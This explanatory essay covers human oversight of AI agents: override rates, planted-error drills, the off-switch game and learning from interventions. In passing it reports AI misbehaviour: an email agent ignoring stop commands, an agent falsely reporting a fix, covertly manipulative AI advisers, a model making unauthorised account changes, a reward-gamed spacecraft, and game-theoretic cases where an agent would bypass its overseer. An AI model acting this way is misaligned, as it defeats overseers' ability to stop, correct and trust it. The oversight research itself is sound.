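For example, an agent might favour comparing changes over time because farms that joined the advisory service may always have had better soil. It might instead warn that farms may have joined after a bad harvest and would have recovered anyway, which could make a comparison of changes misleading. Both arguments are sensible, so an analyst who heard only one would have a reason to choose the method it supported. A coin flip determined which argument each analyst heard, but none of the analysts knew that.

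This defence shows that following the agent can be reasonable, but not that the analysts had compared the two methods. If they had compared them without regard to the agent's preference, the coin should have made little difference. They may reasonably have treated that preference as extra evidence, but it carried no information about which method was better.

A willingness to accept convincing arguments is also less helpful when the adviser has bad aims. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option shifted people's preferences towards such options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants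 still called these advisers helpful. Although these were ordinary personal decisions rather than expert analyses, and the advisers were trying to mislead, the result shows that finding an argument helpful is poor evidence that it led to a good choice.

Even good arguments can cause problems when many people hear them from the same agent. Suppose ten teams study the farms separately and all choose the same measure. Their agreement is useful evidence if each team considered the options independently, but much weaker evidence if they all used an agent that nearly always recommends that measure.

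Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the person's view before offering their own. Asking first might not stop people from deferring to the agent, since analysts who had already stated a preference often did. But it would leave a record of their initial views, so an employer could see when the agent changed their minds and ask why.

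## Overrides as a sign of working supervision

An override may reassure an employer who can't tell whether it corrected an error or expressed a preference, because it seems to show that somebody is watching. Supervision works if the overseer would stop a bad action, which can be true even in a month when the agent does nothing wrong. The override rate, the share of the agent's actions that the overseer overrides, reflects only how the overseer handled the actions that came up that month. In the earlier example, Ruth and Omar both had an override rate of zero, but Ruth could have caught a bad command because she read every command that changed data, while Omar read none.

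Supervision can also work for some kinds of bad actions and fail for others. For example, a developer may always stop a command that deletes a database but never notice a script that drops second addresses.

### Few overrides and the suspicion of rubber-stamping

When an overseer hardly ever objects, people tend to suspect that they approve everything without looking. The reasoning needs three premises:

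1. The overseer overrode few actions.
2. The agent took many more bad actions than that.
3. Someone who was checking would have overridden most of the bad ones.

People usually leave out the second premise, but the argument fails without it. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is bad, a perfect overseer accepts the other 99.9%.

But if an employer knows that the second premise is true, a low override rate becomes strong evidence of a problem. The overseer can't have caught more bad actions than they overrode, so when the override rate is below the base rate:

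highest possible hit rate = override rate / base rate

If 5% of the actions are bad and the overseer overrides 2%, they caught at most 40% of the bad ones.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The paper says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were using their own judgement. The 5% of cases in which they departed from it could include all of its mistakes if it was wrong in 3% of cases, but at most a quarter of them if it was wrong in 20%. The actual error rate is hard to establish because VioGén makes forecasts.

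The third premise can fail because some people check carefully and still don't override. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adds that people may leave a bad output alone if overriding it means filing a report they would struggle to justify. Others check and find nothing. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, this happened to most of the programmers who missed silent defects.

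A falling override rate is ambiguous too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time or as its work becomes more complex, which could mean that they are giving in. It could also mean that the agent has improved, as Claude had when Anthropic's staff began to intervene less. They therefore also propose tracking how long people spend on reviews. If reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, they may have stopped reading. This is a useful warning sign, but a long review doesn't prove that someone was reading, since they may have left the prompt open while doing something else.

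### Many overrides and the appearance of vigilance

The opposite inference is that an overseer who often steps in must be supervising well. Anyone who draws it assumes that people override mainly because they have found a fault, and that they find most faults.

People also override for reasons besides preference and authority. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel "needed". They also imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, which would make this overseer look very active.

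Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, and two overseers each override 40. The first reads the actions and catches six bad ones. The second picks 40 actions at random and catches 0.4 bad ones on average.

| | Overseer who reads | Overseer who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Bad actions caught, of 10 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Good actions stopped, of 990 | 34 | 39.6 |
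| Share of overrides that are right | 15% | 1% |
| Time lost, if a miss costs 20 minutes and a needless stop costs one | 114 minutes | 232 minutes |

Accepting everything would have lost 200 minutes, so the second overseer is worse than no overseer. An employer who looked only at the override rate would rate the two overseers equally. Checking the 40 overrides would help distinguish them, because an overseer who picks at random has less than a one in a million chance of catching six of the ten bad actions.

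An overseer whose overrides are all correct may still miss many bad actions. If 200 of an agent's 1,000 actions are bad and the overseer stops 100 of them with no false alarms, the override rate is 10%, but half the bad actions get through. The rate is high mainly because the agent takes so many bad actions.

The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from either an AI designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Some presumably overrode the unfair system, but if people override fair and unfair advice equally often, their overrides do not single out unfair advice.

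### Planting errors to see who catches them

An employer can test how an overseer would respond to a bad action by deliberately supplying one. Some airport security screeners already face such tests. The EDPS describes a technology called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons or other threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

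*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for people who use AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI's output worse, either by editing it by hand or by instructing the AI to mislead, and checks whether the user notices. In the paper's demonstration, an instruction to mislead made GPT-4o mini link a heart sound to the wrong condition in a medical exam question it usually answered correctly.

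The organisation first decides what mistake to plant, which must be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. It then assesses the risks, runs the drill, checks whether the drill did any harm, and helps people who failed. In one of the paper's examples, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the email system blocks it and flags the doctor.

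A few planted errors are enough to identify an overseer who isn't checking. If the two overseers in the table each faced five, the one who reads would catch at least two about 91% of the time, and the one who picks at random only 1.5%. Small declines are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a group's hit rate had fallen from 60% to 50%, an employer would need nearly 400 planted errors before the fall and as many after it. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would see one planted error about every 20 working days, so that drill could identify doctors who never check but not those who have become slightly careless.

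Hunter and colleagues count a person as over-reliant if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A drill can't show this by itself, because a medical student who accepts a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without the AI. The student may need more medical training rather than a warning about trusting AI. Like any test with seeded errors, a drill also needs ordinary cases to measure false alarms.

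The paper reports no results from drills. It suggests a trial with about 150 medical students, in which some would work alone, some with an AI, and some with an AI and one or two drills. The trial could show whether drills reduce over-reliance or merely make people reject good advice.

### What the tests cost

Organisers must prevent planted errors from doing real damage. With an agent, they must ensure that a planted command can't run, as Anthropic did in the study where testers blocked only about 14% of dangerous commands. Hunter and colleagues note that drills are most realistic, but also most dangerous, when they interrupt normal work without warning. They would let some doctors suspend drills during emergencies, and would never run one in live nuclear command, where even a brief deception could be catastrophic.

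People who expect a test may check more carefully than usual. This helps while the tests continue, but the results may not hold once they stop. Planting ten errors in a batch that already contains ten bad actions also doubles the number, and people intervene more readily when bad actions are more common. An overseer could therefore do well during a month of tests and badly in the month after.

Drills that deceive employees may make them anxious that someone could trick them at any moment, or may lead them to avoid the drills by using AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of each drill to participants afterwards. With agents, an overseer who sees a real attempt to delete a database might also assume it is a drill and respond too slowly.

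The choice of planted errors strongly affects the results. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed some silent defects far more often than others. A company could get almost any pass rate by choosing easier or harder errors. It would learn more by planting copies of mistakes its own agents had made, although this would leave out mistakes nobody had discovered. Planted errors can't test supervision of judgement calls, because there is no wrong answer to plant.

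Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, but they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. People might then concentrate on spotting likely tests. The paper suggests responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives people less reason to game the test.

### Reviewing what the overseer accepted

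A company can avoid deception by having a second person review a random sample of the actions the overseer accepted. This review uses real mistakes and helps estimate how often the agent makes them, which the override rate does not measure.

Bad actions are rare, so finding none in a sample of accepted actions is weak evidence that supervision is working, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. In the example of 1,000 actions, both overseers accept 960. The one who reads accepts four bad actions, and the one who picks at random accepts nine or ten. A review of 100 accepted actions would find nothing wrong about 64% of the time for the first overseer and 35% of the time for the second.

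The EDPS recommends sampling more decisions for review where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For an agent, the company might review every accepted command that deletes data but only a few of those that read files. The EDPS also points out that these reviews happen after the decision has taken effect, so they can reveal poor supervision but may come too late to prevent harm. A second reviewer may also repeat the first one's mistakes. One remedy is for both to judge the action without seeing each other's decision.

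### Four conditions for effective oversight

A failed test shows that something is wrong with supervision but not what to fix. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight should reduce risk and that an overseer needs four things to do this.

The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. Summer Yue lacked some of this power when the email agent OpenClaw ignored repeated commands to stop. Yue knew what was going wrong and wanted to prevent it, so more training in spotting errors would not have helped.

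Overseers also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. Most programmers who missed a silent defect lacked this, because they never ran a test that would have revealed it.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. They treat this as a failure of oversight even though the person may be trying hard, so the remedy is to change the job.

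Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, meaning that they must want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices. Staff could in theory override the system, but many processed notices without proper review. The EDPS describes this as a failure of intentions, though it happened largely because managers set targets for volume.

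An overseer who lacks any one of these may have a low override rate, and no one can tell from the rate which one is missing. The conditions are deliberately vague, since how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the situation, so they are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for certifying that supervision works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's current rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

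Under the same article, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because a tired person can know about automation bias and still approve a dangerous command. Shortly before the law's final adoption, Sterz and colleagues also questioned why it named this bias but not other biases or problems such as exhaustion.

Article 14 sets no minimum override rate and does not require seeded errors. Leaving out a minimum rate is sensible, since a quota would encourage needless overrides. But a provider could meet the requirement to make overriding possible even if nobody ever overrode the system, so compliance with this part of the law doesn't show that anyone is ready to intervene. For some remote biometric identification systems, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for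 areas such as law enforcement.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that shortlists job applicants would probably be covered from the 2027 date, while one that converts a shop's customer records probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

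### A right answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, that even a legal power to override is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. They observed a team in a computational biology laboratory that gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and examined how well the agents did. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing and have some control over it. In the systems they observed, designers put more effort into buttons and prompts for intervening than into helping users understand and observe the agent.

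Auditing an agent means reviewing its work after it finishes. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the team's automatic check. The team found the fault only by examining how the agent had worked.

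Reading the full record is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Monitoring means watching while the agent works. The lead researcher, referred to as Ryo, used a simple graph to check an analysis of how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs should move alternately, so if the lines on the graph didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong. But the graph could look fine even when every label was off by one video frame, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. A good cue can make monitoring much quicker, but only for faults that affect the cue.

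Steering means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. The team disagreed about how much to tell it. A short prompt let the agent choose its own method, while a long one could give away so much of the solution that success was weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

These cases show how supervision can fail, but not how often. The team was testing agents on tasks with known standards and had reason to examine the agents' methods closely. Someone using an agent to meet a deadline would probably check less. Passi and Singh also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because their users become complacent. If so, a low override rate could reflect both a better agent and a less attentive overseer, and the employer would have to test the overseer separately.

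### Whether supervising agents wears down skill

Mitchell and colleagues, whose position paper shares an author with *The Oversight Fallacy*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to AI agents. People who delegate their work get less practice at it, and so become worse at judging whether an agent has done it well. Beginners may never learn the skills.

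The direct evidence for this is limited. The paper cites an observational study that raised the possibility that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. The study is relevant because it concerns experienced professionals, but an observational study can't easily rule out other explanations, such as a heavier workload. The doctors were also using AI to help with examinations, not supervising an agent that acted for them.

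Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help. Less mental activity might be expected when a machine does some of the writing, and it doesn't show that people later wrote worse without AI. The paper also relies on developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, but these may describe boredom, which a break could cure, rather than a lasting loss of skill.

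Two findings fit poorly with the idea that people's skills simply decline as they use agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers' experience with agents did not predict whether they fixed silent defects. In another study, experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new users did. However, neither study tracked the same people's skills over time, and those who use agents most may have started with more skill.

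Supervising agents may therefore wear down skills, especially those people no longer practise, but this evidence doesn't establish that. A better study would follow overseers for a year or more and regularly have them do some of the work unaided after a rest. If they did as well as before, poor attention probably caused their lapses at work. If they did worse than similar people who hadn't used agents, that would be evidence of skill loss.

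Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI as a way to maintain skill. A company that adopted this could also use it to measure whether skill was declining. They also propose having people record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating tasks, and separating the people who oversee an agent from those who benefit when its work passes. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

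### Overseeing plans and limits

One reply to these worries is that people should set limits and review plans instead of trying to judge every action. A developer may not know whether a particular command is safe but does know that the agent should not touch the live database. A limit that enforces this still works after the developer gets tired. Reviewing plans also takes fewer decisions than reviewing actions, and the developer can do it before the agent acts.

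Passi and Singh see steering as necessary but demanding. People have to anticipate what could go wrong, which requires much of the expertise that Mitchell and colleagues fear losing. An agent can also carry out a good plan badly. In the fruit-fly task, the expected method was simple and correct, but the agent didn't follow it properly. Approving a plan to average the results for each fly would not have revealed that the agent later used only one.

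The evidence from earlier studies is mixed. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but many of those rejections may be matters of preference. In Yan's simulation, people who first set rules for the agent stopped fewer unwanted actions than people who decided on each action, mainly because they set the agent to ask for approval and then approved the actions. Firm limits might have worked better, since a "never" rule doesn't depend on anyone paying attention later.

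Researchers could compare the two approaches by planting some faults in plans and others in individual actions, then recording how much harm each group of overseers prevented for the same effort. They would need to count the harm that limits prevented automatically as well as the overrides, because good limits might lower a company's override rate by leaving its agents able to attempt fewer actions that anyone needed to stop.

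## What an agent can learn from being overridden

Overrides can be used to train an agent as well as to stop it, but the right lesson depends on why the overseer stepped in. Suppose the developer stops the script that converts the shop's customer records. If the script drops second addresses, the agent should learn never to drop them, whoever it is working for. If the developer only prefers another layout, the agent should use that layout for this developer but has no reason to impose it on others. If the developer couldn't tell whether the script was safe, the script may have been fine, and the agent might do best to test the next one on a copy of the records first.

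Misreading an override can affect many people quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. If the model learns the wrong lesson from some users' objections, it could work differently for everyone else the same day.

When a human overrides an agent, the agent can stop at once and work out afterwards why the human did so and what, if anything, to change.

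### The off-switch game

An agent can learn from an override only if it allows one. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that maximises value for a person would leave that person able to switch it off. The agent is unsure how much its proposed action is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off, which is worth zero.

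Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such an overseer, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

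Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This falls to 2 when ε is 0.4. If the overseer errs more often than that, the agent does better by acting at once.

If success would do as much good as failure would do harm, an agent that thinks it is probably right should wait for the overseer only if the overseer is wrong less often than the agent would be. An agent that is 99% sure should wait only if the overseer is wrong less than 1% of the time, and one that is completely sure would wait only for an overseer who is never wrong.

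Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a more general formula, for an agent whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of reversal

Responsiveness is how much the overseer's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value. A reversal is any decision that goes against the agent's best guess. If lightning switched the agent off at random, responsiveness would be zero and the agent would only lose by exposing itself to the risk. Omar, who approves everything, also has a responsiveness of zero, but he never reverses a proposal that looks good to the agent, so waiting for his approval only delays the action.

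### An agent that is sure of itself and an overseer who errs

The incentive to wait is weakest when the agent is confident, even if it is wrong. Learning can weaken it further, because an agent that has learned everything it can from its overseer has no uncertainty left for the overseer to resolve. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Losing the incentive would do little harm if the agent had learned the right goal, but an agent that never considered the right goal as a possibility could become increasingly sure of a wrong one as it sees more evidence.

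Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should represent the agent's uncertainty accurately. They warn that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This is good advice but hard to follow, since designers can't easily make an agent uncertain about possibilities that neither they nor the agent have thought of. Designers can still enforce some limits outside the agent, such as a rule that blocks a command even if the agent is certain that the command is safe.

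In the game, an agent also has a reason to ignore a sufficiently bad overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch. But waiting for an overseer who often errs can still be worthwhile when the agent's mistakes would do serious harm. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of an action, and its overseer blocks 13.6% of bad actions and 3% of good ones, the rates in the earlier illustration based on Anthropic's testers. Waiting is better than acting at once if the harm from a mistake is more than about 22 times the benefit of a success, which would easily be true of deleting a live database.

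*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later relaxed the game's assumptions. It works out the agent's best choice for any belief and any pattern of overseer error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics. The game also assumes that the overseer is the agent's only source of information about the goal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

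### Treating an override as a noisy choice

Once an overseer has stopped an action, the agent needs a way to update its beliefs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The person is more likely to choose options that lead to better results, but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of choosing option c* is

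P(c* | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

where the sum covers every option c in the set C. The function ψ turns an option into the behaviour that follows from it, and r is the value of that behaviour to the person. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best.

For a shutdown, the set has only two options, stopping the agent or doing nothing. Doing nothing lets the agent carry on as planned, while stopping it leaves things as they are. In the example above, these are worth ±10 and 0. An agent that was 60% sure its action was good should revise its belief after a stop as follows:

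| β | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Belief that the action was good, after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 5% | 7% |

How much an agent can learn from being stopped depends on the overseer, and ranges from nothing to near certainty. If the agent assumes too high a β, the parameter for how rational the overseer is, it will learn too much from a careless click.

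An agent can learn more from a correction than from a shutdown because the person had more options to choose from. If a developer rewrites one line of an agent's script, the agent can infer that they preferred this version to the other changes they could have made. Jeon and colleagues add that the person also chooses which type of feedback to give. Someone who shuts an agent down when they could have corrected it may think the whole plan is bad.

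These inferences depend on knowing what else the person could have done. If the product offers only a stop button, pressing it doesn't show that the person preferred stopping the agent to correcting it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the options can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person values. The inferences also depend on how the agent describes behaviour. In the earlier email example, the developer would have sent the same words but objected that the agent hadn't asked. The agent can learn this only if it records whether it had permission as well as what the email said.

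The formula for shutdowns also predicts that a person who sees no difference between stopping and continuing will stop the agent half the time, but people who rely on an agent conditionally let it continue by default. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots, is based on the assumption that a person steps in only if their own action seems considerably better than what they expect the robot to do, and that the difference must be larger when intervening takes more effort. A person who doesn't step in may therefore still prefer their own action, but not by enough to justify the effort.

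### Learning from interventions and from silence

A robot can learn from human interventions in several ways, such as copying what the person did after taking over or avoiding whatever led to the takeover. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines the second approach. In its simplest form, this approach scores each step −1 if the overseer stopped the robot and 0 if not, so any step without an intervention counts as acceptable.

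An inattentive overseer corrupts this kind of training. Omar's agent would score 0 for every action, including the bad ones, as if he had read and approved them all. If Anthropic's testers had supplied the scores, 86% of the dangerous commands would have entered the training data as acceptable.

Even a careful overseer produces many misleading scores. In the earlier example, 36 of the ideal overseer's 42 overrides stopped good actions, so most of the −1 scores went to actions that would have been fine. The scores are still informative, because this overseer stopped 58% of bad actions and less than 4% of good ones. A developer can use these rates to treat each stop as evidence, rather than proof, that the action was bad. They can also leave out actions the overseer never opened, if the product records which ones were opened.

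An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from the timing of a stop. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks. The robot's chosen action was about as good just before people intervened as when they left it alone, but its recent progress had usually stalled or reversed before an intervention. Punishing only the last action before an intervention would therefore often punish the wrong one. Likewise, a developer who stops a coding agent after six failed attempts at a repair may not object to the sixth in particular.

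The people's actions were also worse on average than a well-trained robot's, and often followed a different but workable method, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore reward the robot for trying what people did but don't force it to copy them. They also keep this bonus from spreading back to earlier steps, so that the robot isn't rewarded for getting into the trouble that prompted the help. In simulation and on real robots, their method achieved 10–50% higher success than competing methods. A stalled robot is easier to see than a subtle fault in code, so people may time their overrides of coding agents differently.

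Some interruptions supply information the agent never had. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), AI models worked on web tasks, and users sent them necessary details partway through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 4% of tasks with no interruptions and 41% with three. Treating those interruptions as penalties would make no sense, because they supplied details the agent needed.

Interventions can also help researchers find what went wrong inside a model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied models that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request, and used interventions to find a pattern of internal activity linked to asking. Changing that pattern turned 72–100% of needless questions into correct actions in five families of models. In four of the families, the model's internal activity had correctly registered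 the request as clear even when the model asked, so training those models to recognise clear requests would have targeted something that already worked.

The interventions in that experiment came from a fixed rule that had access to the right answer, though people who checked its verdicts mostly agreed with them. Each intervention therefore had a single known meaning, which is seldom true of real overrides.

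### Why one override fits several explanations

Collecting more overrides won't always reveal what they mean. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes one success in five for a failure. The user will come to believe it succeeds 40% of the time. Their choices will then follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 40% of the time.

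An observer who sees only the choices can't tell these users apart, no matter how long the record is. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per user did no better than guessing. The proof covers a fixed bias of this kind. It remains open whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe.

An override log poses a similar problem, although the study did not involve people overriding agents. Suppose a developer stops 10% of an agent's database commands. The agent may have made mistakes in 10% of its commands, and the developer caught them all. The agent may have made no mistakes, but the developer disliked its approach in 10% of cases. Or the developer may have been nervous about databases and stopped one command in ten to be safe. Another thousand commands would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not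 show which explanation is right.

### Finding out the reason

Reading what the person said is often the easiest way to separate these explanations. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, one user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked. Another reversed the agent's finished work and asked for a completely different approach. A third sent a screenshot showing that a feature was still broken after the agent had reported fixing it. The first and third comments identify errors that someone could check, while the second could express a preference.

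Some users don't explain why they override an agent. One asked for a change to a text file, interrupted the agent when it began running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word. The agent can still learn something by comparing the request with what it did. Stated reasons can also be incomplete, as when the analysts in Anthropic's experiment explained their choices using the agent's own arguments.

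Repeated overrides help an agent infer the reason for them if the cases differ in a useful way. If the developer rejects the same layout in five different scripts that all pass the same tests, a preference is a more likely explanation than an error. If they reject scripts only when no test results are attached, they are probably unsure whether the scripts work.

An agent can also create a useful comparison through its next proposal. After the developer stops the conversion script, the agent might offer one of these:

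| Next proposal | An acceptance would suggest that the developer |
|---|---|
| The same script, with a passed test on a copy of the records | Was unsure whether it was safe |
| The same script, with a request for permission to run it | Objected to the agent deciding alone |
| A script that produces another layout | Wanted a different result |
| A script that keeps an address the first one dropped | Had found an error |

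None of these is conclusive. For example, the developer might accept the second script because they are tired of arguing. But each proposal changes only one thing, so the developer's answer is more informative than another approval of a routine command.

Biechy and colleagues show mathematically that making an option fail repeatedly can reveal a user's confirmation bias. An unbiased user soon abandons the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, this test separated most users within 16 to 27 rounds. It can fail to detect a fixed bias, because it may affect biased and unbiased users alike. They also say that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in practice, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. An agent should therefore study its overseer by asking real questions about real alternatives rather than staging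 failures.

Questions also take up the overseer's time. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type of feedback expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty most, after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes the person. By this standard, an agent should ask about a layout it will use in a hundred scripts but not about one it will use once. Asking after every override would add to approval fatigue.

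### When the overseer may be wrong

An agent that learns from objections has to judge whether each one is justified. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement in seven AI models. Each model answered questions, and a simulated user then pressed it to change its answer. Conceding counted as a hit when the model's answer was wrong and the user was right, and as a false alarm when the reverse was true.

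The researchers could therefore calculate d′, which here measures how well a model distinguishes justified objections from unjustified ones, and c, which is lower when it concedes more readily. For GPT-6 Luna Pro, two kinds of pressure gave the same sensitivity but very different criteria:

| Pressure from the user | Conceded when the user was right | Conceded when the user was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
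| Claimed to be an expert | 55.5% | 5.3% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| Kept repeating the objection | 82.8% | 21.3% | 1.72 | −0.07 |

Repetition made the model more likely to accept any objection, whether or not the user was right. Measuring only how often it conceded to users who were right could therefore make it seem better at accepting corrections. Part of the difference between repetition and claimed expertise may come from the number of attempts, since users could repeat an objection five times but claimed expertise at most three times.

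Other models were much less selective. When users claimed expertise, Llama 3.3 70B conceded to 99% of those who were right and 97% of those who were wrong. Training it on its own concessions would put many user mistakes into its training data. When users cited a source that the model couldn't check, five of the seven models became more likely to concede and four of them became worse at telling who was right.

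Basta and colleagues also instructed three models to change an answer only if a new check or a sound argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, Llama's rate of conceding to those who were wrong fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of conceding to those who were right also fell, from 99% to 38%. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna more reluctant to concede (a higher criterion) but no better at telling correct objections from incorrect ones (sensitivity).

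These d′ values are only approximate measures of judgement. Users were right when they challenged a model's incorrect answers and wrong when they challenged its correct ones, so the two kinds of challenge involved different questions. Answers to questions that a model consistently gets wrong may be harder for it to reconsider.

Conceding an answer is also different from taking an action. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule. The system's report gave them more reliable evidence than the user's word. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority.

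In that experiment, the company had set the rule and the user had no right to override it. An agent therefore needs to know who may override what, as well as whether an objection is correct. When a person with that right tells it to stop, it can comply without conceding that its work was wrong. Complying does little harm if stopping is safe, and it leaves time to check the objection before any training changes the agent's future behaviour.

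### Rewarding an agent for few overrides

A company might try to avoid these difficulties by rewarding an agent whenever nobody overrides it. Pronovost and colleagues show how this can fail, using a simulated spacecraft that had to land. The overseer stopped the craft only if it descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid being stopped succeeded by keeping the craft in the air, so it never landed.

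Pronovost and colleagues explain this geometrically. They represent each way of behaving as a point that records how often the machine takes each action in each situation. The points with the fewest interventions form one face of a many-sided shape. That face may contain only the best behaviour if the overseer stops every departure from it, but if the overseer stops only a few dangerous actions, the face is large and includes many useless behaviours that avoid intervention.

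Their solution is to keep the machine close to its earlier behaviour, which already contains some knowledge of the task, while it learns to avoid interventions. With this method, the spacecraft learned to land. The method also worked in simulation when interventions were late, missed or mistaken, but it depends on having useful behaviour to start from.

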